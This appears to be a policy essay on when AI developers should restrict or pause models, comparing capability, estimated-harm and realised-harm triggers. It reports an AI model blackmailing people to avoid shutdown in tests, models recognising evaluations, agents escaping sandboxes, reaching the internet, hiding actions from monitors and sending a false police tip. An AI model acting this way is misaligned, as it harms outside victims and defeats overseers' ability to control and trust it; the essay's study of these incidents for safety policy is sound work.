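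Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview in April is the clearest case so far of a company holding back a model because of what it can do. But according to the system card, Anthropic did not base the decision on its Responsible Scaling Policy, which has no threshold for hacking. The policy had only ever listed cyber operations as something to assess, and GovAI found that the February 2026 version dropped even that without explanation. Anthropic could have sold Mythos Preview to anyone without violating the policy.

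The gap probably wasn't due to a lack of foresight, since two of Karnofsky's six tripwires concerned hacking, OpenAI had a hacking threshold, and GovAI reports that Karnofsky led the work on Anthropic's new policy. GovAI guesses that Anthropic thought such attacks were unlikely to be catastrophic. A rule that lists specific dangers needs a fallback for those it leaves out, such as a duty to hold back a wide release whenever a model is far stronger than its predecessor in any area that could cause serious damage.

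### How the measurements go out of date

Tests stop being useful once models score near the top. Anthropic says Mythos Preview saturated many of its most concrete, objectively scored tests. The company then had to rely on trends, which are noisy, and on staff reports, which are subjective. On the virology questions with images, Opus 4.6 had already scored more than twice the experts' average, so a higher score from Mythos Preview gave little information about danger. AISI had the same problem within months, when a newer version of Mythos Preview completed both of AISI's simulated networks.

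Comparing a new model with an older one saves work, but it can only carry over what the first assessment established. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 didn't advance beyond Mythos Preview, and that catastrophic risks from releasing it remained low with current safeguards. Mythos Preview had gone to a few dozen organisations, so a weaker model was not necessarily safe to release to the public. Opus 4.8 also needed its safeguards, and Anthropic tested it with and without them.

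Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reports this of Mythos 5. Their behaviour in a test may therefore not match their behaviour elsewhere.

A test result can be out of date within weeks even if the test was good. The newer version of Mythos Preview took over the 32-step network in six of ten attempts, up from three, and finished a second network that no model had completed before. AISI notes that such jumps don't always come with a new release. Anthropic had already given the newer version to its partners, according to The Decoder. A threshold decision should therefore apply to a particular version with particular tools, and lapse when either changes substantially. This is one reason evaluations have to continue after release.

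### What to do when nobody can rule it out

Policies usually treat a capability threshold as either crossed or not crossed, but the important cases have fallen in between. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity", and OpenAI was in this zone when it paused some of its work on Astra.

The right response depends on its cost. Let p be the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, H the expected harm that a measure would prevent if it has, and C the cost of the measure. Considering only these factors, the measure is worth taking when p is greater than C/H. Suppose B4 would cause $10 billion in expected harm if it has crossed the threshold, and that either vetting customers or delaying release for six months would prevent that harm. If vetting costs $20 million and the delay costs $4 billion, vetting is worthwhile when the chance is above 0.2%, and the delay when it is above 40%. The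 $10 billion is itself uncertain, but the two percentages are so far apart that the estimate could be badly wrong without changing the order in which Brackley should act.

For safeguards that impose little burden and are easy to reverse, a rule should therefore treat a capability threshold as crossed when the developer cannot rule out that it has been. Anthropic did this for biology. This approach inconveniences some legitimate users. Fable 5's classifiers, which also cover hacking and copying the model, redirect requests in just under 5% of sessions, and some of those requests are harmless.

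If a test result would justify a long delay but is uncertain, the developer should at least delay the release briefly. It would set a fixed date, run the hardest test it can before then, and have someone with no stake in the release judge the result. If the answer is still unclear on that date, the developer could release the model to vetted users first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Without a fixed date, a developer could wait forever or, more likely, announce that the evidence was inconclusive and go ahead with the release.

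Developers will be tempted to resolve doubts about whether a model has crossed a threshold in whichever way demands less of them. GovAI reports that one of Anthropic's own reasons for changing its policy was its incentive not to declare that it had crossed a high threshold, since crossing one could mean very expensive protections or a pause. Anthropic's decisions about Mythos Preview give some reason for concern. For known biological weapons, where the safeguards already existed, Anthropic acted without deciding whether the model had crossed the threshold. It decided that the model had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research, which would have triggered much more demanding work, but it was less confident in that conclusion than for any earlier model. Anthropic did have evidence, since it attributed the model's unusually large gains to causes other than AI-accelerated research.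 Still, outsiders should check such a judgement most carefully when crossing the threshold would place heavy demands on the developer.

Treating a threshold as crossed whenever a developer cannot rule the danger out also makes the threshold less useful politically. If every new model gets the safeguards for this reason, the threshold no longer separates dangerous models from the rest. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but found that its own uncertainty made its case to them weak.

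### When rivals carry on

Suppose Brackley holds back B4 and a rival releases an equally strong model with no safeguards. Brackley's customers and the criminals can both switch to the rival's model. Brackley has lost business by delaying, and the world may be little safer.

Some companies' safety rules allow for changes based on what competitors do. According to the Frontier Model Forum, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another company verifiably releases a similarly capable system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also say publicly that it has relaxed its safeguards and stay more protective than the other company. Under Google's policy, its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

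Anthropic's earlier policies also had such a clause, in a footnote, and GovAI describes how it broadened. The 2023 version applied only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version applied whenever another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic promised to remain more cautious than that developer and to press the US government to act.

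A promise to stay more cautious than the least careful competitor allows standards to fall a long way. If one company drops its protections, a second may lower its own to just above that level, and a third may lower its own to just above the second's.

In February 2026, Anthropic removed the commitment to pause that the footnote had qualified. It argued that a lone pause would let the least careful developers set the pace, and gave three other reasons: its thresholds had proved ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could provide some of the protections needed at later thresholds alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which considers security against the most capable states' top-priority operations "currently not possible". According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors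 are blazing ahead".

Anthropic replaced the commitment with regular risk reports, public, nonbinding safety goals, and promises that depend on competitors. If it has a clear lead, it promises to delay models that could automate or greatly speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. If every competitor near that level can make a strong case that its own models are safe, Anthropic will also delay until its protections match theirs. If a competitor merely adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will try to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

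These promises leave out the most likely situation, in which several companies are closely matched and at least one is careless. Anthropic would say the omission is deliberate, because a delay achieves the least in that situation. But the danger is also greatest then, and a government would have to act because no company has promised to.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider every lab's safety promises worthless. GovAI's reviewers were at first mostly negative. They worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would weaken their own policies without offering anything in return. They also thought that pausing, unlike publishing a risk report, would have been a believable warning because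 it required a sacrifice. They later viewed the new policy more favourably, because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause and preferred an honest policy to one it wouldn't follow.

GovAI is right that an unkeepable promise is worth little. Anthropic's argument is weaker for measures short of a pause. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, it knew that others would soon catch up. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later completed AISI's 32-step network in three attempts out of ten, matching Mythos Preview's initial result. The restriction was still useful because software makers could repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. A company with a lead of a few months can do a lot of good by acting alone, and Anthropic could have promised in its policy to do so.

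### Whether the conditions had already been met

Some critics say that conditions people would once have accepted as grounds for stopping, such as deceptive behaviour or serious help with weapons, have already occurred, and that no company paused. In test scenarios where people were about to shut it down, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail them.

The charge is largely fair about how expectations have shifted, but it is harder to argue that Anthropic broke its written rules. The old policy called for a pause only if the company lacked the required safeguards, and Anthropic had those safeguards when Opus 4 came close to the biology threshold.

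However, Anthropic changed several requirements as its models approached them. In October 2024, it turned a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive independently into a checkpoint that prompted only more testing and faster preparation. On May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. In February 2026, it removed a threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher. That same month, it reported that such abilities were becoming harder to rule out in Opus 4.6. The new policy took effect on the day Anthropic's staff got wide access to Mythos Preview.

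Anthropic gave reasons for the changes, and some are good. It argued, for example, that biological misuse was more likely to come from many people defeating a model's safeguards than from an employee stealing its weights. Companies should also be able to correct a threshold they set too low. But an outsider can't tell an honest correction from a convenient one if the developer makes it alone, just before the old threshold would take effect. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May 2026. It would help if any loosened threshold applied only to models whose training began after the change.

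The new policy requires Anthropic to publish a discussion of how a significantly more capable model changes its assessment of risk. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, claims that the company missed the deadline. Anthropic published the system card on April 7 and treats that as the date of deployment, but it announced the same day that many partners had already been using Mythos for several weeks.

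## Estimated harm as the trigger

When B4 breaks into five networks out of ten, Brackley learns what the model can do, but not how many criminals would use it, how often they would succeed, or how much damage their attacks would do. A risk threshold sets a limit on the estimated damage, so a developer can cross it even if nobody is hurt.

A trigger based on estimated harm usually sets a maximum probability for harm of at least a given size over a given period. Brackley might set a limit of 0.5% on the chance that B4 leads within a year to an attack costing over $1 billion. Its analysts put that chance at 2%, so Brackley would have to add safeguards and estimate the risk again before releasing the model.

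### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Other industries have used such limits for decades. In US aviation, according to Koessler and colleagues, the probability of a failure that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) converts this to one catastrophic failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flight.

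The UK nuclear industry has two limits for the risk of death to a member of the public. A risk above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, operators have to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Some regulators are much stricter about large accidents. The Dutch nuclear limit for an accident that kills 10 × N people is a yearly probability of 10^-5/N². An accident that kills ten people can have a yearly probability of at most one in 100,000, and one that kills a hundred has to be a hundred times less likely.

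AI companies can't simply copy a risk limit from elsewhere, because existing limits vary widely. The limit on the annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

A limit also has to specify which dangers count towards it. US regulators used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast from a rocket launch. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. Without a combined limit, a company could divide one danger into many small ones and keep each below its limit. Similarly, if five AI companies each release a model that only just meets the limit, the public faces five times the risk that the limit seems to allow.

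### Turning a risk limit into a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues advise companies to set a capability threshold by choosing a risk limit, modeling how the capability could lead to harm, and working out how much of the capability would take the risk over the limit.

Suppose a government decides that no model may add more than 0.05 successful attacks on power grids a year, or one every 20 years. Analysts believe that 20 groups a year attempt such an attack and that each has a 1% chance of success. With B4's help, each group's chance would rise to 1.5%.

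added attacks per year = groups × (chance with the model − chance without it)

= 20 × (1.5% − 1%) = 0.1

B4 would add twice as many attacks as the limit allows. The largest permitted rise in each group's chance of success is the limit divided by the number of groups, 0.05/20, or 0.25 percentage points. A model therefore reaches the capability threshold when it raises that chance from 1% to 1.25%. This raises the chance of at least one successful attack in a year from 18% to 22%.

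This threshold depends on the number of groups, which nobody knows well because many plots fail unnoticed. The table shows what happens if the analysts' estimate is ten times too high or too low.

| Groups attempting an attack each year | Successful attacks B4 adds per year | Compared with the limit | Largest permitted rise in each group's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | One-fifth of it | 2.5 percentage points |
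| 20 | 0.1 | Twice as high | 0.25 percentage points |
| 200 | 1 | 20 times as high | 0.025 percentage points |

B4 has the same abilities in every row. Brackley could release a model that more than tripled each group's chance of success if there were only two groups, but with 200 groups, almost any useful help would be too much.

The model may also change the number of groups that attempt an attack. If B4 made such attacks look feasible and ten more groups tried one, there would be 30 × 1.5%, or 0.45, successful attacks a year. That is 0.25 more than without B4, or five times the limit.

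Even if everyone agreed on 20 groups, Brackley would struggle to test for a rise of 0.25 percentage points. An experiment would need about 28,000 attempts with the model and 28,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

Splitting the attack into steps makes the test more practical. Suppose attackers get into a grid's control network half the time and have a 2% chance of completing the remaining steps once inside. If B4 helps only with getting in, the threshold is a rise from 50% to 62.5% on that step, which Brackley could detect with about 240 attempts in each group. The split also shows how much the remaining steps limit the attackers, since even if B4 made getting in certain, their overall chance of success would rise only from 1% to 2%.

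Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. A model may help a great deal with information and still add little risk if the physical steps remain very hard. They also warn that analysts who overlook alternative routes will underestimate the danger. If attackers can obtain a virus in two independent ways, each with a 10% chance of working, their chance of obtaining it is 19%.

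### The most principled threshold and the least reliable

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than the alternatives because they directly limit the risk of harm, which is what people want to avoid. A capability threshold can restrict an ability that turns out to be harmless. Companies that set capability thresholds without estimating risk may unknowingly accept far more danger from hacking than from biological threats. Estimating both risks in a common unit, such as expected deaths, would reveal the difference.

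A company could estimate harm without adopting a limit on it. By adopting a limit, the company commits to acting on its estimates and has to decide how much risk is acceptable before it knows how its own model did. It can still choose the cheapest safeguards that work, whereas a rule that lists particular safeguards may soon be out of date.

The main argument against risk thresholds is that risk estimates are poor. There have been few incidents to learn from, and nobody understands well why AI systems fail. Companies and governments each hold only part of the relevant information.

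Poor estimates also weaken the argument for deciding in advance. A limit stops Brackley from declaring afterwards that a high risk is acceptable, but gives it a reason to produce a low estimate. An analyst who assumes two groups instead of 20 lowers a model's estimated risk from twice the limit to well below it. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and asking different people about different steps, so that nobody can easily steer the total. That should help, though someone still has to choose the scenarios and multiply the answers.

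Another objection is that people can use a general-purpose technology in so many ways that its developer can't foresee or be responsible for all of them. Koessler and colleagues accept this and think limits make the most sense for single events that cause large-scale harm, particularly where no other company that built on the model could be held responsible.

Someone also has to decide how many expected deaths are acceptable in return for a useful model. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make this choice, without saying so, whenever they release a model. The researchers would prefer regulators to make it, because the public bears most of the harm. Their reply answers the moral difficulty well, but it doesn't improve the estimates.

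They therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. If Brackley estimated a risk above the limit, for example, it might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. It could also keep a capability threshold that seemed too lax based on its estimates, if it had good reason to distrust them.

### What recent estimates look like

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) turns a test result into a risk by estimating the chance that one person or a very small group would cause an epidemic with an engineered virus. In the main scenario, AI enables an extra 10% of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them produce workable attack plans. The model uses the number of people at various levels of training and the shares of them who could make a virus, would try, and would avoid being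 stopped. It combines these with the chance that an attack starts an epidemic and the number of people who would die.

Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. The table gives 90% ranges in brackets.

| Yearly estimate | Without the AI help | With it, and no new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
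| Chance of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths, Righetti | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Expected deaths, reviewers | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

Any limit between 0.15% and 1.4% a year falls inside both of Righetti's ranges for the chance of an epidemic, the one with the AI and the one without it. A regulator with such a limit couldn't be confident that the risk was below it without the AI, or above it with the AI.

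People seem to agree more about how much AI would multiply the risk. It rises about sevenfold in Righetti's estimate and sixfold in the reviewers'. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly chance of any human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities, which is a fivefold rise. These results aren't fully independent, since the institute helped run a forecasting survey for Righetti's report. A limit on the multiple couldn't replace a limit on the risk itself. As Koessler and colleagues point out, 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

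Estimates for hacking are no more precise. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack by estimating the number of attackers, how often each tries, their chance of success and the damage. The AI available in 2025 increased the modelled risk in seven of the nine. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI on one kind, ransomware attacks on small and medium businesses, and language models simulating experts provided the estimates for the other eight. Where both made estimates, the humans expected much larger increases in risk, sometimes more than ten times as large. One human expert's figure for attackers with AI was a third of the baseline figure for attackers without it, apparently because the expert had ignored the baseline.

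The modellers advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, but hope that publishing them will show experts where they disagree. A numerical prediction is also much easier to check against recorded losses than a prediction that damage will rise "significantly". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes AI risk modelling as nascent compared with practice in other safety-critical industries.

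A rough estimate can be good enough to support a decision. Anterola and colleagues start from worldwide cybercrime damage of about $500 billion a year, though the true figure could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year. Their result is proportional to the starting figure, so it could be as low as $14 billion or as high as $136 billion, but even the low figure is far above the $1 billion they use for comparison.

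That conclusion depends on the researchers' guesses about how much the model helps attackers, and they left out any help it gives defenders. But even with the lowest figure for the cost of cybercrime, their estimate of the added damage would have to be more than 13 times too high for the real damage to be below $1 billion. The comparison is loose, because the $1 billion comes from a California law about single incidents, while most of the $68 billion comes from many small crimes.

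Their result for restricted access is much less certain. To stay under $1 billion, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would get from a public release, and nobody has shown that vetting customers achieves this. For biology, they found the evidence too limited to produce an estimate.

For hacking, they propose extra safeguards once a model can complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack. Here too, they don't use the dollar estimate as the trigger, and they would keep the threshold even if the estimates of harm changed. This follows Koessler and colleagues' advice.

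### Naming an outcome without a probability

Some companies start from harm but don't estimate how likely it is. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), Meta's framework lists catastrophic outcomes that the company must try to prevent, including the fully automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network and widespread economic damage from fraud and scams. Meta promises to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario leading to one of these outcomes and safeguards can't reduce the risk enough.

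Working backwards from an outcome helps a company avoid testing for abilities that don't matter. But Meta's threshold depends on whether a model could enable a scenario, even if that scenario is very unlikely. The model must also enable it "uniquely". If two companies have models that could enable the same attack, each can argue that its own model doesn't meet the threshold because the other's could enable the attack too.

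Google's threshold for hacking mentions expected harm "at severe scale" but gives no number. OpenAI's "High" threshold depends on what the model can do. Anterola and colleagues note that a model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google's. For example, if Brackley gave B4 only to 50 carefully vetted companies, the model's hacking ability would be unchanged, but the expected harm might be small.

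Stelling and colleagues graded the published frameworks of 12 companies for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. Meta scored highest for defining a risk tolerance, meaning the most risk a company would accept, with 22%. OpenAI scored 16%, xAI scored 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. Across all 65 criteria, the scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, whose policy has since changed.

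The percentages reflect SaferAI's own idea of a good framework, which draws on industries with decades of practice. SaferAI also developed the risk models by Murray and colleagues. The graders looked only at what companies had written, so a company with good private estimates could still score badly. But they also found that no company had stated what probability of severe harm it would accept, and that finding doesn't depend on the scoring.

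Some developers had stated the size of the harm. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's figure was more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. But nobody can tell whether a model exceeds these limits unless the developer also says what probability of such harm is too high. Righetti's main scenario adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. Righetti values these deaths at about $100 billion and considers them severe harm under OpenAI's definition. But the estimate of 12,000 deaths comes from a roughly 1% yearly chance of an epidemic that could kill millions, and OpenAI hasn't said whether a 1% chance is too high.

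Companies have a reason to leave the probability out. Writing "we accept a one in 10,000 chance of killing a thousand people" would badly damage a company's reputation and hurt it even more in court. This is another argument for having a government choose the number.

### How strictly to apply an estimate

In autumn 2024, before any of these risk models appeared, researchers from GovAI, the OECD and Oxford asked 166 experts about different kinds of threshold. The experts rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, they supported capability thresholds (1.13) and risk thresholds (1.07) and were close to neutral on compute thresholds (0.28). The table gives more results from *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*.

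| Statement about risk thresholds | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| A company that exceeds one should examine the system further before deploying it | 1.49 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay below them | 1.44 |
| The lack of reliable ways to estimate risk makes them hard to set and apply | 1.23 |
| They should inform decisions about deployment | 1.22 |
| They should help to set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
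| Exceeding one should lead to a strict decision, such as a ban on deployment | 0.00 |

The experts were more enthusiastic about letting risk thresholds inform deployment directly than about using them to set capability thresholds, which Koessler and colleagues consider the most important use of risk thresholds. This may be because "inform" commits a company to very little. Private-sector experts were less keen on basing capability thresholds on risk, with an average of −0.08 compared with 0.70 for everyone else. The survey had no question about whether thresholds were a good idea, and its lead author, Jonas Schuett, also co-wrote the paper by Koessler and colleagues.

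The experts were right to be wary of a strict rule based on a single estimate. A better rule would use the whole range of plausible estimates. If the entire range is above the limit, as it appears to be in Anterola and colleagues' figures for public access to a model like Mythos Preview without strong safeguards, the developer should wait or restrict access. If the entire range is below the limit, the estimate gives no reason to delay. If the limit falls inside the range, as it easily could for Righetti's epidemic, the estimate can't show whether the harm would exceed the limit. The developer should then use a capability threshold instead and adopt any cheap safeguards in the meantime.

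Under this rule, if the agreed range ran from two to 200 groups, Brackley would gain nothing by choosing two as its best guess. It would want to narrow the range, either by gathering better evidence or by dishonestly leaving out the high estimates. Someone other than Brackley should therefore set the range.

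## Realised harm as the trigger

Because estimates of future harm are so uncertain, a rule could instead take effect only after harm has happened. Brackley could train and release models as it liked until one of them caused a stated amount of damage. Brackley would then have to stop until it had fixed the cause.

A rule triggered by realised harm doesn't require forecasts, but someone has to discover the harm and trace it to a model. In 2026, this often took months.

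### From an event to a decision

Suppose criminals use B3 to break into a hospital's network. Before the attack can affect decisions about B4, someone has to notice it, trace it to B3 and report it, and then Brackley or a regulator has to act on the report. Each step takes time, and each fails for some attacks.

Victims often don't notice harm. Claude models broke into the systems of three outside organisations during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, and Fortune (2026) reports that none of the three had detected the intrusion on its own. The earliest incidents happened in April 2026, but Anthropic began looking for them only on July 23, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure of a similar incident, according to PBS. It had to review more than 141,000 test runs. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the search later grew to 481 million transcripts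 and found four models that had reached the open internet.

A victim who notices the harm may not realise that a model was involved. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was trying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder, leaving the name and contact fields blank. The tip was in the website's records, marked as spam, but the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026).

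| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| July 18 | Claude sends the tip | 0 |
| September 28 | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| October 7 | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| October 9 | Anthropic publishes a report and wider limits on internet access in its tests | 83 |

Most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew there was something to report.

A harm-based rule can discourage companies from finding and reporting harm. If a reported incident would stop work on B4, Brackley has a good reason not to search its logs, and a company that never looks will have a cleaner record than one that reads 481 million transcripts. Aviation offers a partial solution. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of safety problems from American pilots, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within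 ten days. An AI rule could similarly treat a hidden incident much more harshly than a reported one.

Even a prompt report may come too late to guide decisions about the model involved. If the hospital attack happens in March and investigators trace it to B3 in August, Brackley may have released B4 by then. Someone would then have to work out which of B3's weaknesses B4 has inherited.

Some attacks are lost at each step before they reach the regulator, and these losses multiply. Suppose criminals use B3 in 100 attacks, victims notice 60, investigators trace a fifth of those to the model, and half of the traced attacks reach the regulator. The regulator hears of six. A rule that stopped Brackley after ten reported attacks would stop it after about 167 real ones.

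### What the law counts as an incident

California nearly passed a law that relied heavily on realised harm. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have made developers of the most expensive models write and follow a safety plan. Under earlier drafts, the state's attorney general could have sued a developer for breaking these rules before anyone was hurt. In August 2024, Wiener accepted amendments that let the attorney general seek the main penalties only if a violation had caused death, injury, or the loss of property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A court could still order a developer to comply.

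If Brackley had skipped its tests on simulated networks and released B4, it would have broken the amended law but escaped the main penalties unless B4 then caused damage or was about to. Anthropic had asked for a change of this kind, arguing that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked and that the state should judge companies by results. This was reasonable in 2024, because the science of evaluation was so young. But the change made the penalty depend partly on luck, and for the catastrophes that most worried the bill's supporters, the state would have imposed it after a disaster the company couldn't pay for. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

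SB 53, which California passed a year later, moved back towards allowing the state to act before harm occurs. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published safety framework, whether or not anyone was hurt, and incidents now mainly trigger a duty to report them.

| Rule | What the developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury caused by theft of or tampering with a model's weights, or by loss of control of a model | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
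| | Harm from a catastrophic risk, which means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cost over $1 billion | Same |
| | A model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Same |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Largely the same events | 72 hours after determining that an incident happened |
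| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after learning of the model's involvement |
| | A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| | A death | 10 days |
| | Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

Most of these categories require someone to have suffered harm. The main exception is California's clause on deception, which covers a near miss that revealed a larger danger. New York's RAISE Act was broader when the legislature passed it in June 2025. It would have counted the theft of a model's weights, or a model acting without a user's request, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. Amendments then brought the act much closer to California's law.

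The deadlines start only once the developer knows about the incident. Anthropic told the police nine days after discovering the false tip, within California's 15-day deadline, but it had taken 72 days to discover the tip. The tip probably wouldn't have counted under any of the three rules, because it hurt nobody. Under the EU code, companies should look for incidents in police reports, the news, social media and research papers, but that search would miss intrusions the victims hadn't noticed. Requiring developers to search the logs of their own tests every month would shorten the delay more than a tighter deadline would.

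The US government now expects companies to report smaller incidents too. On October 9, 2026, officials said AI companies must notify affected parties and deal with security incidents involving their models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. A Federal Trade Commission spokesman said immediate disclosure was "not optional". Other laws are poorly suited to these events. Knowingly giving the police false information is a crime in Pennsylvania, but The Indian Express' *Anthropic discloses rogue AI incident involving fake homicide tip to police* notes that the law applies to "a person".

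None of the reporting deadlines requires a developer to stop training. In the company policies that METR surveyed, the conditions for halting development concern models that develop dangerous capabilities before safeguards are ready. When companies have stopped work after an incident, they have mostly decided case by case.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model that hundreds of millions of people used through ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong, and they changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

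Automated evaluations of the update's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process, and it released the update based on the evaluations and the user trial. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

Several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem. One was a new training signal based on whether users gave an answer a thumbs up or a thumbs down. OpenAI thinks the changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. The trial with real users also measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery, so the flattery counted in the model's favour.

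The sycophantic GPT‑4o update probably caused harm, although nobody measured it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so some of them surely received bad advice when it could hurt them. OpenAI acted on the model's behaviour and users' comments about it, without waiting for proof that anyone had been injured. A rule requiring such proof could have left the update running for months.

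OpenAI also added evaluations for flattery to its release process and promised that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release, even if the only evidence was its testers' judgement.

### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

After the July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two main reasons: the incident, and early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking. Realised harm and a capability threshold therefore both contributed to the decision.

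OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems and extend its monitoring. Under the new procedure, staff were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false.

On September 20, a research model that was supposed to search for information offline found a way to contact an outside chatbot and asked it for help with the task. An automatic shutdown failed, and staff stopped the test by hand two and a half hours after receiving an alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. If the alert was top priority, staff took five times as long as the August procedure allowed.

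The model did no known damage, so this was a near miss. OpenAI still stopped the training run, and then all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. In its safety case, the written argument that the work was safe, OpenAI had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI said it would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked its own system to look for other gaps.

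OpenAI found several weaknesses when teams of AI agents broke out of their restricted environments using previously unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes. In some cases the agents reached the internet, although none found an easy way to do this while hiding from the monitors. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on October 1. Repairing only the gap that the September model used would have left the others open.

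In a pilot review earlier in the year, the outside research organisations METR and Redwood Research also found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but that the reviewers had not verified this.

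OpenAI's reason for stopping in September is a better trigger than an amount of damage. An event had shown that an assumption the company used to justify the work was false. Nobody had to be hurt for OpenAI to stop, and it knew from the false assumption what it had to fix before resuming. Brackley could adopt this as a rule by listing the assumptions behind each training run, such as "B4 cannot reach the internet during tests", and promising to stop any work that depended on an assumption that failed.

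According to OpenAI, the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and a company that chooses its own assumptions may choose vague ones. Someone outside the company should therefore review the list of assumptions beforehand and confirm the repair afterwards.

### Anthropic's tests on live websites

Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23, the day its review found that Claude might have reached the real internet. The test environment was meant to be sealed, but someone had misconfigured it, and the models had been told they were in a simulation. Anthropic also paused some training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

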